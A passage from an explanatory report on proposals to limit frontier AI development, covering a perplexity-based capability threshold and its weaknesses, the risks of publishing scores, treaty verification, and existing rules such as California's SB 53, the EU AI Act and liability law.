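| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that important new abilities have emerged as perplexity fell, though nobody could have predicted which ability would emerge at which level. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply before anyone knew which abilities to test for. It would also remain meaningful if AI systems took over more of the research.

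Pachocki lists several weaknesses in his proposed perplexity limit. Developers use different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Teaching a model to reason at length greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still produce a much more capable model. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, and near it, a small improvement might bring a large jump in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief and researchers at Google DeepMind have raised objections, including that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

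Armstrong and his colleagues' result suggests that publishing scores has another drawback, because the scores show each developer how close its rivals are. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A company that learns it is slightly behind might respond by skipping safety work. Pairing the scores with an agreed limit, and evaluators to check it, would reduce the danger by preventing that response.

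Checking an agreement between countries would be harder. Amodei compares a limit on AI improving itself to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

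### The rules that already apply

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, says that California and New York law require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

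SB 53, a California law, holds a developer to the framework it wrote. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its best-known promises may not be the ones a court would enforce.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. Scripps News says the accord commits the companies to police themselves, and notes that Amodei's proposals go further.

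Competition law can deter developers from agreeing to delay releases. Two developers that privately made such an agreement might be breaking the rules against collusion, even though the delay would make their customers safer. Amodei has therefore asked the American government for an exemption that would let rivals discuss limits. A developer can still announce a delay on its own and hope that others follow.

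Ordinary liability law also applies, and Amodei says that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued. In the two-developer example, a penalty changes the outcome only if it is large enough. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed, so a fine of that size would hardly change *c*, though damages for a breach that harmed thousands of other companies might change it noticeably.
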